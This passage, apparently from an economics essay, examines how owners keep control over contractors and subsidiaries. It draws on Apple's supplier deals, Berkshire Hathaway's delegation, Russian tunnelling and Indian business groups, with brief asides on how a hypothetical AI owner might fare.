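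Apple and GT Advanced Technologies signed the agreement at the end of October 2013. Apple owned the factory building in Mesa, Arizona. GT owned the furnaces inside, eventually about two thousand of them, and expected to employ around 700 people there, according to Laser Focus World's *Sapphire maker GT Advanced Technologies files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2014). Apple agreed to advance about $578 million in instalments, which GT would repay over five years from 2015. GT told investors that Apple did not guarantee to buy any particular amount of sapphire, although GT had to keep a minimum capacity available and accept limits on selling to others. Those limits made the furnaces useful mainly for supplying Apple.

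Apple stopped paying GT after $439 million. In a settled case in 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that GT had missed Apple's performance targets, which allowed Apple to withhold the last $139 million and demand early repayment of money it had already lent. In September 2014 Apple announced new iPhones without sapphire screens. By the end of that month GT had about $85 million in cash, according to MacTech's *GT Advanced files bankruptcy* (2014), and on 6 October it filed for bankruptcy. Later that week it asked the court for permission to stop making sapphire, which would eliminate 890 jobs. GT called Apple's terms "oppressive" and "burdensome", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *GT Blames Burdensome Apple Terms in Sapphire Halt*.

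Under a settlement later that month, GT was to sell the furnaces and give Apple part of the proceeds, according to ABI's *GT Advanced to Sell Its Sapphire Furnaces*. Apple's chance of recovering its $439 million therefore depended on what other firms would pay for two thousand furnaces that GT had installed to serve Apple. The building, which Apple had owned throughout, was much easier to reuse, and in 2015 Apple announced plans to turn the site into a data centre.

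Squiller blamed Apple's bargaining power, but GT accepted the harsh terms before it installed the furnaces and then missed the targets it had agreed to, so this is not a clear case of hold-up. The terms didn't help Apple much either, because a contract can make a contractor bear the losses only until the contractor runs out of money. After that, the owner doesn't have the product and can't fully recover its losses from anyone.

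Apple could easily afford the loss, since $439 million was less than one day's sales. It may have worried more about how its treatment of GT Advanced looked to its other suppliers, because it needs many companies to invest on its behalf. It opposed the release of Squiller's declaration partly because it feared for those relationships, according to ABI's *Judge Orders GT Advanced Bankruptcy Papers Unsealed*.

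### What contractors learn

When Apple owns the machines in a contractor's factory, the contractor's staff still keep what they learn by using them. In *Apple in China* (2025), the journalist Patrick McGee argues that Apple taught Chinese manufacturers much of what they know about making advanced electronics. It sent engineers to work in their factories and bought machinery for them, and by its own internal estimate was investing $55 billion a year in the country by 2015. Chinese phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi could then draw on the same suppliers and workers.

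The division of profits suggests that Apple nonetheless stayed in charge. Kenneth Kraemer, Greg Linden and Jason Dedrick calculated in *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (2011) that Apple kept 58.5 percent of the price of an iPhone 4 as profit, while workers in China received 1.8 percent. Apple's gross margin on products was still 36.8 percent in 2025, against roughly 6 percent for Foxconn, its largest assembler. Foxconn has to compete for iPhone orders with other assemblers, including China's Luxshare. A contractor that Apple could not replace would presumably charge much more.

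Competition explains why no single contractor has been able to dictate terms to Apple, but it doesn't address McGee's concern, which is about skills that thousands of firms and their workers share. A second supplier in the same city doesn't help if the government restricts both. Apple has been moving assembly to India, which made about a fifth of its iPhones in the year to March 2025. That summer, Bloomberg reported that Foxconn had told more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians to leave its Indian iPhone factories, after reports that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from sending technology and skilled staff abroad.

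It is harder to tell how much Apple's teaching has helped its competitors. Apple's sales in Greater China fell from $72.6 billion in 2023 to $64.4 billion in 2025, while Huawei recovered. That fits McGee's account, but patriotic buying or a weak Chinese economy could also explain the drop.

### What the buyer still has to do

Apple had about 166,000 employees in 2025, many of them in its shops, while Norway's fund had a few hundred. Much of the work Apple keeps for itself is working out what to ask suppliers for. It spent $45.8 billion on research and development in the year to September 2026, about five times what it spent on property and equipment. It has to specify each part closely enough for another company to make it, check what the supplier delivers, and prepare a second supplier before it needs one.

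Sometimes Apple has to take over the work as well. In 2017 it sued Qualcomm, which supplied modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network, and charged for the patents on them. Apple used Intel as a rival supplier, but Intel could not deliver a 5G modem in time. In 2019 Apple settled, resumed buying from Qualcomm, and bought most of Intel's modem business for $1 billion. It released its first phone with a modem of its own design in February 2025. Although Apple had far more money than it needed, it took almost six years to produce an alternative to one supplier, and it had to run the engineering team itself.

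An AI that used contractors as Apple does could probably buy steel, electricity and standard computers with very little management, as long as it could pay the market price. For products that no one else wanted, it would need its own designers and inspectors, and some way to cope if the only supplier failed. That work would grow with the number of such products, however much money the AI had.

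## Berkshire Hathaway: whole companies left to their managers

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran for more than half a century, buys whole companies and mostly leaves them to their managers. Apple, by contrast, directs its suppliers closely but owns hardly any of them. Berkshire's businesses include the car insurer Geico, the railroad BNSF, several electric utilities, and makers of bricks, chocolates and underwear.

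Berkshire Hathaway's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 387,815 employees, of whom 28, or about one in 13,850, work at the head office in Omaha, Nebraska. The company has 51 businesses outside insurance and lists 14 insurance operations.

The 28 do not include the managers inside the subsidiaries. Berkshire's energy company has a corporate office with 34 people, and Marmon, an industrial subsidiary, has more than 100 businesses in eleven groups. Berkshire therefore has plenty of hierarchy, nearly all of it outside Omaha. It probably comes closer than any other large company to the owner imagined earlier, who holds many separate firms and puts someone else in charge of each.

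### What the head office does

Berkshire's chief executive decides how to use the cash its businesses generate. BNSF generated $8.1 billion in cash from its operations in 2025 and paid $4.4 billion of it to Berkshire as dividends, while the insurance companies paid $29 billion. The chief executive can use this cash to buy another company, shares in listed companies or Berkshire's own stock, or leave it in US Treasury bills. The chief executive also judges how well each business is doing, and the head office chooses who runs it and sets their pay.

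The way Berkshire pays its managers greatly reduces the need to supervise them. In the shareholder letter for 1994, Buffett explained that when a business used a lot of capital, Berkshire charged its managers a high rate for additional capital and credited them at the same rate for capital they returned. A manager who builds a warehouse that earns less than the charge loses pay, so headquarters doesn't have to review the plans.

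The subsidiaries decide almost everything else, including prices, products, hiring and most safety rules. In a 2010 memo, Buffett told his managers to consult him only about changes to retirement benefits and unusually large investments or acquisitions. He also asked them to protect Berkshire's reputation and to tell him who should take over if they died overnight.

Greg Abel, who became chief executive in January 2026, has promised to keep this system. In his first letter to shareholders he wrote that Berkshire has "no layers of management" over its non-insurance businesses and sets them no targets. In the same letter he introduced Adam Johnson, the head of the private-jet company NetJets, as president of a group of 32 of these businesses. Johnson's new post looks very much like a layer of management. With 19 businesses outside the group, Abel now has about 20 people to follow closely instead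 of 51. Under Williamson's control-loss model, the post would be one more handover at which some of the owner's intention can be lost, but Abel presumably thinks that following 51 businesses himself would be worse.

Abel has also hired Berkshire's first general counsel. Abel writes that operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, is the best measure of BNSF's performance, and that he will be disappointed if it doesn't improve substantially over the next few years. This isn't a formal target, but BNSF's managers almost certainly understand that he expects them to raise the margin.

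Abel has been fairly active with Berkshire's money. Fortune (2026) reported that in the second quarter Berkshire invested $10 billion in Google's parent company and bought back about $4.5 billion of its own shares, and Abel's first big deal was an $8.5 billion bet on housing. Chapman (2026), in *Warren Buffett steps down as Berkshire Hathaway chairman*, reported that Buffett gave up the chair in September to his son Howard, whose job is to guard the company's culture. Abel has been in charge for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether managers have lost any independence.

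### The puzzle of selective intervention

An owner like Berkshire seems to get the benefits of both independence and common ownership. Each company, left alone, should do as well as it did when independent. If the head office notices something the managers have missed, such as two subsidiaries that could share a depot, it can step in. The combined firm would then never do worse than its parts and would sometimes do better, so merging everything into one enormous firm would be profitable.

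Williamson called this policy selective intervention, and in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) he asked why firms don't use it to grow without limit. He answered that the owner cannot make the necessary promises believable. Suppose a founder sells a trucking company to a conglomerate and stays on to run it. To keep the founder working as hard as before, the buyer promises the founder all profits above a fixed return. But the founder no longer owns the trucks, and can raise this year's profits by skipping maintenance. The buyer controls the accounts, and can lower the founder's share by charging more overheads to the trucking company or writing off its trucks faster.

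Both sides can foresee this, so they are likely to settle on a salary and a modest bonus, with maintenance rules that somebody has to enforce. The founder then works less hard than an independent owner would, and the conglomerate has to do some of the supervising it hoped to avoid.

The promise to intervene only when useful has the same weakness. A court will hear a dispute between two independent companies, but it will rarely tell a head office to stop interfering in its own divisions. Managers who know the head office might intervene also spend time lobbying it to do so in their favour.

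Berkshire relies on its reputation in place of an enforceable promise. It has kept most of the companies it bought for decades, and families who care what becomes of their firms sometimes offer them to Berkshire first. The head of Bell Laboratories, a family-owned maker of rodent poison, wrote to Buffett suggesting that he look at the company, and Berkshire bought it in 2025. If Berkshire began to meddle, it would receive fewer such letters. A new owner, human or AI, would have no such record to lose and would have to build one before managers had much reason to believe its promises.

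### Formal and real authority

Berkshire can overrule any of its managers, but it rarely knows enough about a decision to see a reason to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to belong to whoever has the relevant information. An owner that hasn't studied the options can do little except accept what the manager proposes. As an owner acquires more companies, it has less time to learn about each one, so it loses real authority over them even though its legal rights stay the same.

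In their model, an owner and a manager each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Let *E* be the probability that the owner finds out and *e* the probability that the manager does. An informed owner chooses its favourite project, which is worth 1 to the owner. An uninformed owner accepts the proposal of an informed manager, which is worth α to the owner, a fraction close to 1 if the two want similar things. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of studying the projects, the owner can expect to gain

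*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

A manager who expects the owner to choose anyway has less reason to study the projects, so *e* falls as *E* rises. Suppose, to take invented figures, that *e* is equal to 1 − *E* and α is 0.9:

| Chance that the owner is informed | Chance that the manager is informed | Chance that the manager's choice prevails | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
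| 20% | 80% | 64% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

An owner who gives moderate attention does worse here than one who gives none, because the manager has largely stopped trying and the owner doesn't know enough to compensate. This depends on how similar their aims are, which α measures. If α is 0.5 or less, more attention always raises the owner's gain, at least before subtracting the effort it takes.

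Aghion and Tirole noted that an owner might deliberately overload itself by taking on more subordinates than it can follow. Berkshire's tiny head office may work this way. Twenty-eight people can't second-guess the managers of a railroad, a dozen insurers and a chocolate maker, so the managers can safely assume that their own work will decide the outcome. Berkshire appoints managers so carefully because leaving them alone works only if they usually want what the owner wants.

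An AI that delegated to other AI systems might not need to worry about their motivation. If a subordinate system worked equally hard however often the AI overruled it, the AI would gain nothing by staying ignorant of the business that system ran. But an AI that owned more businesses than it could study would still have to give real authority away.

### Pilot: a fight over one year's profits

In 2017 Berkshire bought 38.6 percent of Pilot, a chain of American truck stops controlled by the Haslam family. In January 2023 it raised its stake to 80 percent and took control. The family kept the other 20 percent, with a right to sell it to Berkshire at a price that depended on Pilot's earnings in the previous year.

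The family sued Berkshire in Delaware in October 2023. It alleged that Berkshire had changed Pilot's accounting in a way that reduced reported earnings, and with them the price of the family's stake. Berkshire denied doing anything improper. The next month it alleged that James Haslam had secretly promised payments to Pilot executives if they raised profits in 2023. Higher profits would have made the stake more expensive. The family denied the allegation. They settled in January 2024, just before the trial, so no court decided whether either allegation was true. Berkshire bought the remaining 20 percent that month for $2.6 billion.

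The price formula would have given both sides a motive. If the whole company is priced at ten times its annual earnings, for example, an extra $1 million of profit in 2023 adds $2 million to the price of a 20 percent stake. A seller could share some of that with the executives and still gain, even if they had raised the profit by putting off repairs. Williamson's trucking company has the same two problems. Its owner can adjust the accounts, and its managers can favour this year's profits over the condition of the business.

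Whatever happened at Pilot, Berkshire's 80 percent stake didn't settle whom Pilot's executives were working for. Berkshire solved that problem by buying out the only other owner. In his letter, Abel also regrets that Berkshire's contract kept it from managing Pilot between 2017 and 2023, and writes, "That mistake will not happen again." Berkshire is unusually hands-off, but it still wants the right to step in from the start.

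### PacifiCorp: who decides to switch off the power

Over Labor Day weekend in 2020, four wildfires in Oregon damaged more than 2,000 properties during a windstorm. Residents sued PacifiCorp, a utility that Berkshire has owned since 2006. Their lawyers say the company saved money by not insulating its lines or trimming trees, and had no plan for cutting off the power before a dangerous storm. PacifiCorp denies negligence, but in 2023 a jury found it grossly negligent for leaving the power on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Berkshire Utility Presses Wildfire Appeal With Billions at Stake* (2026).

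In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals set that verdict aside because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. The decision also canceled $1.25 billion in awards to 201 plaintiffs. The state's Supreme Court heard the plaintiffs' appeal in November and then decided to examine all the alleged errors in the case, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026). Further damages trials must wait, and both sides must file new briefs in early 2027. If the plaintiffs ultimately win, PacifiCorp could owe tens of billions of dollars.

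By the end of June 2026 PacifiCorp had agreed to about $2.3 billion of wildfire settlements with people outside the class action, and in February it agreed to pay the federal government another $575 million over six fires in Oregon and California, as Stempel (2026) reports in *Berkshire-owned utility's wildfire lawsuits head to Oregon Supreme Court*. Together these come to more than half of the $5.1 billion that Berkshire paid for the company.

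Cutting the power to a particular valley on a windy night is an operating decision that nobody would expect the head office in Omaha to make. But the head office could have asked beforehand whether PacifiCorp had a plan. The Californian utility PG&E had gone bankrupt over wildfire claims in 2019, and power companies in California were already cutting off electricity in high winds. Asking would have taken almost no effort, but in 2020 the head office would have had to pick out this question from all the others it might have put to dozens of businesses. Selective intervention requires an owner to know when to intervene, and an owner who leaves the details to others often doesn't. In his shareholder letter for 2023, Buffett admitted that he had not foreseen how badly things could turn out for utilities, and called this a costly mistake.

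Berkshire has some protection by default, because PacifiCorp is a separate company and American law generally stops people with claims against a subsidiary from collecting from its parent. Abel insists that PacifiCorp is not "an insurer of last resort". In the worst case, Berkshire could probably lose PacifiCorp and keep everything else. An AI that owned its subsidiaries through ordinary companies might get the same protection, but only where the law recognised its ownership or that of someone acting for it.

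### Three years of sales to Iran

Berkshire owns Iscar, an Israeli maker of metal-cutting tools with a subsidiary in Turkey. Between December 2012 and January 2016, the Turkish company sold tools to a local distributor, knowing that they would go on to Iran. The sales broke Berkshire's own policies and American sanctions, which applied because Berkshire owned the company. The US Treasury found 144 shipments, worth $383,443. Managers in Turkey had hidden the trade from their superiors, partly by using private email accounts.

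Berkshire learned of the sales from an anonymous tip, about three years after they began. It investigated, reported itself to the Treasury, and agreed in 2020 to pay $4.1 million. The offenders worked several levels below the head office in Omaha, in a business too small to affect any figure that the head office was likely to look at. An owner that relies on tips to learn of such violations can't be sure how many others it hasn't heard about.

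### Whether the trust pays

In the shareholder letter for 2009, Buffett conceded that Berkshire was sometimes late to notice problems with its managers. He thought a few visibly bad decisions did less harm than the many decisions a bureaucracy would make too slowly or not at all. His partner Charlie Munger likewise preferred choosing trustworthy people to building systems for checking on them.

A rough calculation supports this defence for frequent small wrongs, but much less for rare disasters. If Berkshire employed supervisors equal to 1 percent of its workforce, at $150,000 each, they would cost about $580 million a year. PacifiCorp's settlements so far, spread over the six years since the Oregon fires, come to about $480 million a year, and supervisors would surely not have prevented all of that. The Iranian sales cost less than 1 percent of what a year of supervision would. But if PacifiCorp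 eventually had to pay $20 billion, that would be more than $3 billion a year, and supervisors would have been worth hiring even if they reduced the risk only somewhat.

Leaving managers alone also has costs that don't lead to court cases. BNSF's operating margin was 34.5 percent in 2025, while that of Union Pacific, its main rival in the western United States, was about 40 percent. Abel estimates that each percentage point is worth about $230 million a year in cash, so the gap is worth well over $1 billion a year. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two railroads carry and where. Still, a more demanding owner might have closed part of it years ago, and the loss is probably larger than the losses from all the known misconduct at Berkshire's subsidiaries combined.

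From 1965 to 2025 the market value of a Berkshire share grew by 19.7 percent a year, against 10.5 percent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, with dividends included. Nearly all of that advantage came when Berkshire was smaller. Over the last twenty years, the annual figures in Berkshire's report compound to 11.3 percent a year for Berkshire and 11.0 percent for the index. Neither comparison measures the effect of delegation very well, because much of Berkshire's wealth comes from Buffett's choice of shares and from investing insurance premiums before claims fall due. But the figures do show that an owner can leave hundreds of thousands of employees to their managers for decades without falling behind the market.

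This is the most encouraging case so far for an AI that wanted to own a great deal and manage very little. Berkshire receives the income it asks for, can replace a manager who disappoints it, and can count on that manager to leave. Owners elsewhere have not always been able to count on that.

Berkshire's main difficulty now is finding things to buy. According to Funk (2026), in *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*, it held $377.4 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, up from $365.5 billion three months earlier, even after large purchases of its own shares. Abel liked Bell Laboratories so much that he wished it had been ten times bigger. An owner who means to leave companies alone for decades has to choose them and their managers far more carefully than one who accepts average companies and buys the whole market, as Norway does. A handful of people in Omaha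 still do that work for Berkshire.

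## Russia in the 1990s: how insiders take value from outside shareholders

Outside shareholders in Russian companies in the 1990s had the same kind of claim as Norway's fund has on the companies in its portfolio. Few lost their shares, but many received almost nothing from them because the people who ran the companies moved the profits elsewhere.

Insiders could take value from outside shareholders largely because of how Russia privatised its economy. From 1992 to 1994 the government turned about 14,000 state enterprises into companies and gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares. Most enterprises chose a scheme that let workers and managers buy 51 percent cheaply, and the managers could usually count on the workers' votes. Outsiders bought some of the rest, often through investment funds that collected vouchers. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* (Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski)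 surveyed 148 of these funds, which held shares in about 5,000 enterprises, and concluded that the funds had little influence on how insiders ran the enterprises. *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes* (Fox and Heller, 2000) traces many later abuses to this allocation of shares and to enterprises whose boundaries made no commercial sense.

In 1995 and 1996 a second scheme, loans for shares, gave a few well-connected businessmen large stakes in oil and metals companies. They lent the government money against the shares and, when it didn't repay, ran auctions in which they or their allies bought the shares. In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) agrees with critics that this looked corrupt, but thinks they were wrong about most other things, including the harm they said it did to Russian growth.

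### How value leaves a company

Economists took the word "tunnelling" from the Czech Republic, where people used it for managers who emptied privatised companies as if through a tunnel. A common method is transfer pricing, in which a company trades with a business that insiders own, at a price they choose.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an oil producer pumps 10 million barrels a year at a cost of $8 each, and that the market price is $15. Insiders own 51 percent of the producer and all of a trading company that buys its oil. They can have the producer sell at $15, or at $9 and let the trading company resell at $15. The results, before tax and in millions of dollars, are:

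| | Oil sold at $15 | Oil sold at $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's profit | 70 | 10 |
| Trading company's profit | 0 | 60 |
| Insiders' share of both | 35.7 | 65.1 |
| Outside shareholders' share | 34.3 | 4.9 |

The outsiders still own 49 percent of the producer and have a right to 49 percent of its profit, but little profit is left to share. Each dollar the insiders move costs them 51 cents as shareholders of the producer and brings them a dollar as owners of the trading company. They would gain even if 40 cents of that dollar went on bribes, lawyers and offshore accounts, so tunnelling can destroy a good deal of value as well as move it.

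Insiders are more tempted to take money out of a producer when they control it through a chain of companies. If they own 51 percent of a parent company that owns 51 percent of the producer, they control the producer but have a claim to only about 26 percent of its profit, so each dollar they move out costs them about 26 cents.

Insiders can do the same with assets, by having the company sell an oil field to their own firm for a tenth of what it is worth. They can also leave the assets in the company and reduce the outsiders' share of it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 100 shares, of which outsiders hold 49. It issues 200 new shares to the insiders at $100,000 each, a tenth of what each existing share is worth. The company is now worth $120 million. The outsiders still own 49 shares, but there are now 300 in total, so their stake has fallen from $49 million to $19.6 million.

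Shareholders usually have a right to vote on large asset sales and new share issues, so insiders may need to stop them from voting, either by asking a friendly court to disqualify them or by altering the share register. Most Russian shares existed only as register entries, and in the early 1990s many companies kept or controlled their own registers. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminium smelter deleted from its register a stake of about a fifth held by the London metals group Trans-World. This was much cruder than transfer pricing because it took ownership of the shares as well as the income.

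### Yukos and its subsidiaries

The banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky and his partners gained control of the oil company Yukos through the loans-for-shares program. Yukos owned a little over half of three large producing companies, and outsiders held much of the rest. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, report that Yukos's accounts for 1996 showed revenue of $8.60 a barrel, about $4 less than it should have been. They estimate that Khodorkovsky's group skimmed more than 30 cents from every dollar of revenue, while Yukos fell behind on wages and taxes.

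In 1999 Yukos asked the shareholders of the three producers to approve issuing large numbers of new shares to little-known offshore companies and selling oil to Yukos's affiliates at very low prices. Yukos didn't have enough votes to pass the proposals alone, and Russian law required shareholders with no interest in a deal between related companies to approve it. Just before the meetings, a judge ruled that the minority shareholders had acted together in breach of antimonopoly law and barred them from voting, and the proposals passed. Yukos accused the largest of these shareholders, the investor Kenneth Dart, of trying to force it to buy him out at an inflated price. Dart settled at the end of the year.

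Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, who co-wrote the paper, had helped draft Russia's 1995 company law. They knew that Russian courts were weak, so they tried to write a law that shareholders could enforce themselves, mainly by voting. But at the Yukos subsidiaries, a single court order was enough to stop votes from being counted. Dmitry Vasiliev, the head of the federal securities commission, investigated and then resigned in October 1999, complaining that he had too little support to protect investors.

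Ordinary lawsuits were not much better. A shareholder who complained about transfer pricing had to prove what an offshore company had earned and who owned it, and had few ways to force the company to disclose either. Judges were often open to bribes or pressure from local officials. Even a shareholder who won might find nobody willing to enforce the judgment. Kraakman and colleagues, who had supported rapid privatisation, concluded that it leads to massive self-dealing in a country without good institutions to control such behaviour.

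As with the Norwegian fund's AI screening, better information would not have given the outside shareholders more power. They already knew what was happening at Yukos's subsidiaries, and anyone could roughly estimate their losses from the price of oil.

### What courts in rich countries allowed

Western European courts were much more honest, but they also allowed some tunnelling. *Tunneling* (2000), by Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, describes cases from countries with good judges and developed markets. In a French case, the Peronnet family controlled SARL Peronnet and set up another company, which the family alone owned, to buy land and build a warehouse. SARL Peronnet then rented the warehouse. Minority shareholders complained that the family had taken a business opportunity that belonged to all shareholders. The court sided with the family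 because the warehouse served SARL Peronnet's interests and the family had not acted solely to benefit itself.

A company may need a warehouse and still pay too much rent for it. Johnson and colleagues argue that judges in civil-law countries such as France tend to accept a transaction that has a plausible business purpose and breaks no specific rule. Common-law judges are more likely to ask whether the transaction was fair to the other shareholders. Neither kind of judge can easily detect small differences in price. A court that would stop a company from selling oil at half price may do nothing about a 3 percent discount, even though that comes to $30 million on a billion dollars of annual sales.

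### What buyers pay for control

Insiders can most easily take value in ways nobody can prove in court, so economists can't simply add up what they take. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) estimates it from the prices buyers pay for controlling blocks of shares. Such a buyer gets the same dividend per share as everybody else, plus whatever benefits control brings. The difference between the price per share paid for the block and the market price after the announcement is therefore an estimate of those benefits.

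In January 1999, the Ofer brothers bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation at 508 shekels a share, and after the announcement the shares traded at 363. They paid 40 percent above that market price for 53 percent of the shares, so control was worth about 21 percent of the market value of all the shares.

Dyck and Zingales collected 412 such sales from 39 countries, not including Russia, between 1990 and 2000. They left out deals in which the law tied the price of the block to the price offered to other shareholders. On average, control was worth 14 percent of a company's equity. Country averages ran from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. They were above 25 percent in ten countries, including Italy, Austria and Mexico, and 3 percent or less in fourteen, including the United States, Britain, Norway and South Africa. The published version, *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), uses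 393 sales and gives the same average and range.

Some of these figures are shaky. A country could enter the sample with only two sales, and a study that compared the prices of voting and non-voting shares put Brazil's premium at 23 percent instead of 65. A buyer may also pay for prestige, or pay too much. But buyers from countries with weaker protection for investors paid more for control, even when the company was abroad, which suggests that at least part of the premium reflects what they expected to take from outside shareholders.

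The premium has probably fallen since. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) examined sales between 1999 and 2007 and found significantly lower values over time, although investor protection still mattered. The premium also seems to depend on who gains control. *Does State Ownership Hurt or Help Minority Shareholders?* (Heugens, Sauerwald and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,354 transactions in 54 countries and found that private benefits fell when a state took control, especially where the law restricted self-dealing.

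Share prices already include a discount for losses to insiders, so the control premium is closer to a measure of what passive investors never own than to a further loss. An AI with small stakes in a thousand companies would receive none of this value, while an AI that bought a controlling block in one company could collect it at the other shareholders' expense.

### Following profits through Indian business groups

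In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan tried to trace the money directly. A family in India may control a dozen separately listed companies while owning a large share of some and a small share of others. It gains by moving profits from the companies where its share is small to those where its share is large. These transfers are hard to tell apart from ordinary differences in how well companies do.

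The researchers use industry-wide changes in profit to detect when somebody is draining a company. If other cement makers become more profitable, a cement company's profits should also rise, by an amount the researchers can predict from its size. If somebody is draining the company, its profits will rise by less than predicted. The missing money should turn up in other companies of the same group, and more should go missing from companies in which the family owns a smaller share.

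Bertrand and colleagues applied this to about 18,600 annual company records from 1989 to 1999. When an industry's results implied one extra rupee of profit, an independent company reported 1.05 rupees more and a company in a group only about 0.75. Within groups, each additional percentage point of shares held by directors, who were often family members or friends, raised the company's reported gain by about 0.03 rupees. An extra rupee in one company also slightly raised profits at the others in its group, which accounted for about 61 percent of the shortfall. The rest may have gone to private companies outside the data or been lost in the transfers. The tunnelling appeared in miscellaneous and one-off items further down the accounts, which outsiders find harder to check, and not in operating profits.

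Jordan Siegel and Prithwiraj Choudhury dispute this in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2010). They point out that companies in the same industry can react differently to a good year, because a company with its own laboratories and specialised staff has different costs to adjust than one that buys in what it needs. Indian groups invested more in research and skills than other companies did. After allowing for these differences in strategy, Siegel and Choudhury found that the groups were on average well governed and did not tunnel.

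Their objection explains why group companies and independent ones respond differently. It explains the other results less well, because strategy would have to vary with the directors' shareholdings inside each group, in just the way needed to produce those results. The figure of 30 percent missing probably overstates theft, but the overall pattern still looks suspicious. An average is also a poor guide to the worst groups, whose shares a passive owner of the whole market would hold too.

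### What limits the taking

A model by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2001), in *Investor protection and corporate valuation*, brings together two of the limits, the law and the operator's own stake. Let *a* be the controlling shareholder's share of the company, *d* the fraction of profit diverted, and *k* a measure of how much the law adds to the cost of diverting it. In a simple version, the controller receives, for each dollar of profit,

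*a*(1 − *d*) + *d* − *kd*²/2.

The controller receives a share *a* of the profit left in the company, plus the fraction *d* diverted, minus the cost of diverting it, which rises faster as the amount grows. The controller does best by diverting *d* = (1 − *a*)/*k*, where *k* is higher when the law is stronger. If the law is weak, with a *k* of 2, a controller who owns 10 percent of the company takes 45 percent of the profit, and one who owns 60 percent takes 20 percent. With a *k* of 10, they take 9 percent and 4 percent.

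La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large companies in 27 rich economies. Investors valued companies more highly in countries with better legal protection for shareholders, and when the controller owned a larger stake. But a larger stake also makes the controller harder to remove. Dyck and Zingales found that buyers paid a higher premium for blocks of shares with more than half the votes, by nearly 10 percent of the company's equity.

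*The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, an NBER paper by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, compares how well the law in different countries protects outside shareholders. Lawyers around the world were asked about an imaginary Mr James, who owns 60 percent of one company and 90 percent of another and has the first buy trucks from the second. Each dollar the first company overpays costs him 60 cents through his stake in the buyer and brings him 90 cents through his stake in the seller. The results favoured combining full disclosure with approval by shareholders who have no conflict of interest.

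India has since adopted a similar rule. Li, in *Do Greater Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?*, compared companies before and after the change and found that a binding vote helped filter out harmful deals, which many minority shareholders voted against. Singh and Kumar (2024) found that India's 2018 reforms had more effect than those of 2013 and 2015, and shifted the mix of deals towards beneficial ones. Russia also had a rule requiring disinterested approval in 1999, so the Indian results probably depend on courts and regulators that let shareholders vote.

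Institutions that have nothing to do with shareholders may help just as much. When Dyck and Zingales compared several possible restraints at once, newspaper circulation and tax compliance had the strongest links with low private benefits. A controller may fear public shame, and a tax inspector wants to know what a company really earned for much the same reason an outside shareholder does. In the oil example, selling at $9 cuts the producer's taxable profit from $70 million to $10 million, so an inspector who challenges the price also protects the shareholders. Because the sample has only 39 countries and the restraints tend to occur together, the data can't show which of them reduce private benefits.

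The need to raise more money can restrain an operator even where the courts are bad. In 1997 BP paid $571 million for 10 percent of Sidanko, another Russian oil company. Two years later a rival, Tyumen Oil, used bankruptcy proceedings to buy Sidanko's best subsidiary for $176 million, far less than BP thought it was worth. BP got little help from Russian judges. But Tyumen wanted an American government bank to guarantee almost $500 million in loans, and BP lobbied against the guarantees. In December 1999 the US State Department held them up, and Tyumen soon agreed to return the subsidiary in exchange for about a quarter of Sidanko. Small shareholders lacked this leverage because they couldn't get the State Department to act for them.

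This restraint weakens when an operator no longer expects to need investors. Eric Friedman, Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton argue in *Propping and tunnelling* (2003) that controllers sometimes put their own money into a struggling company because they want it to survive and make them money later, but take what they can if its prospects get bad enough. The fight over Yukos's subsidiaries came after oil prices and Khodorkovsky's bank collapsed in 1998, when few foreigners would have lent to his group anyway.

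After 2000 Khodorkovsky had more to gain from a good reputation. Yukos published accounts to Western standards, appointed foreign directors and paid large dividends, and its market value rose from less than $1 billion in 1999 to more than $20 billion by 2003. His group owned most of the shares, so it gained far more from that rise than it could have by underpaying for oil. Investors who bought in 1999 and kept their shares also made large gains over those four years.

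In October 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Khodorkovsky. They then billed Yukos for more than $20 billion in taxes and sold its main production subsidiary, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Outside shareholders lost nearly everything along with the insiders. Good behaviour by Yukos's managers could not protect outside shareholders from the state. The state could also leave foreigners holding shares they could not sell, as Norway's fund found in 2022.

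## Alipay, Arm China and Nexperia: owners whose managers stopped obeying

Most outside shareholders in Russia held minority stakes, so insiders could outvote them. Owners with much larger stakes have also lost control. Yahoo and the Japanese company SoftBank together owned more than 70 percent of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, when its founder moved its payment business to a company of his own. The two main shareholders of the chip-design company Arm China together held 83 percent but took almost two years to remove its chief executive. The Chinese company Wingtech owns all of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia but has not been able to run it since October 2025.

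At Alipay and Arm China, managers took control from the owners. At Nexperia, governments intervened first, and the managers of its Chinese factories then stopped following instructions from headquarters.

### Alipay: a payment business changes hands

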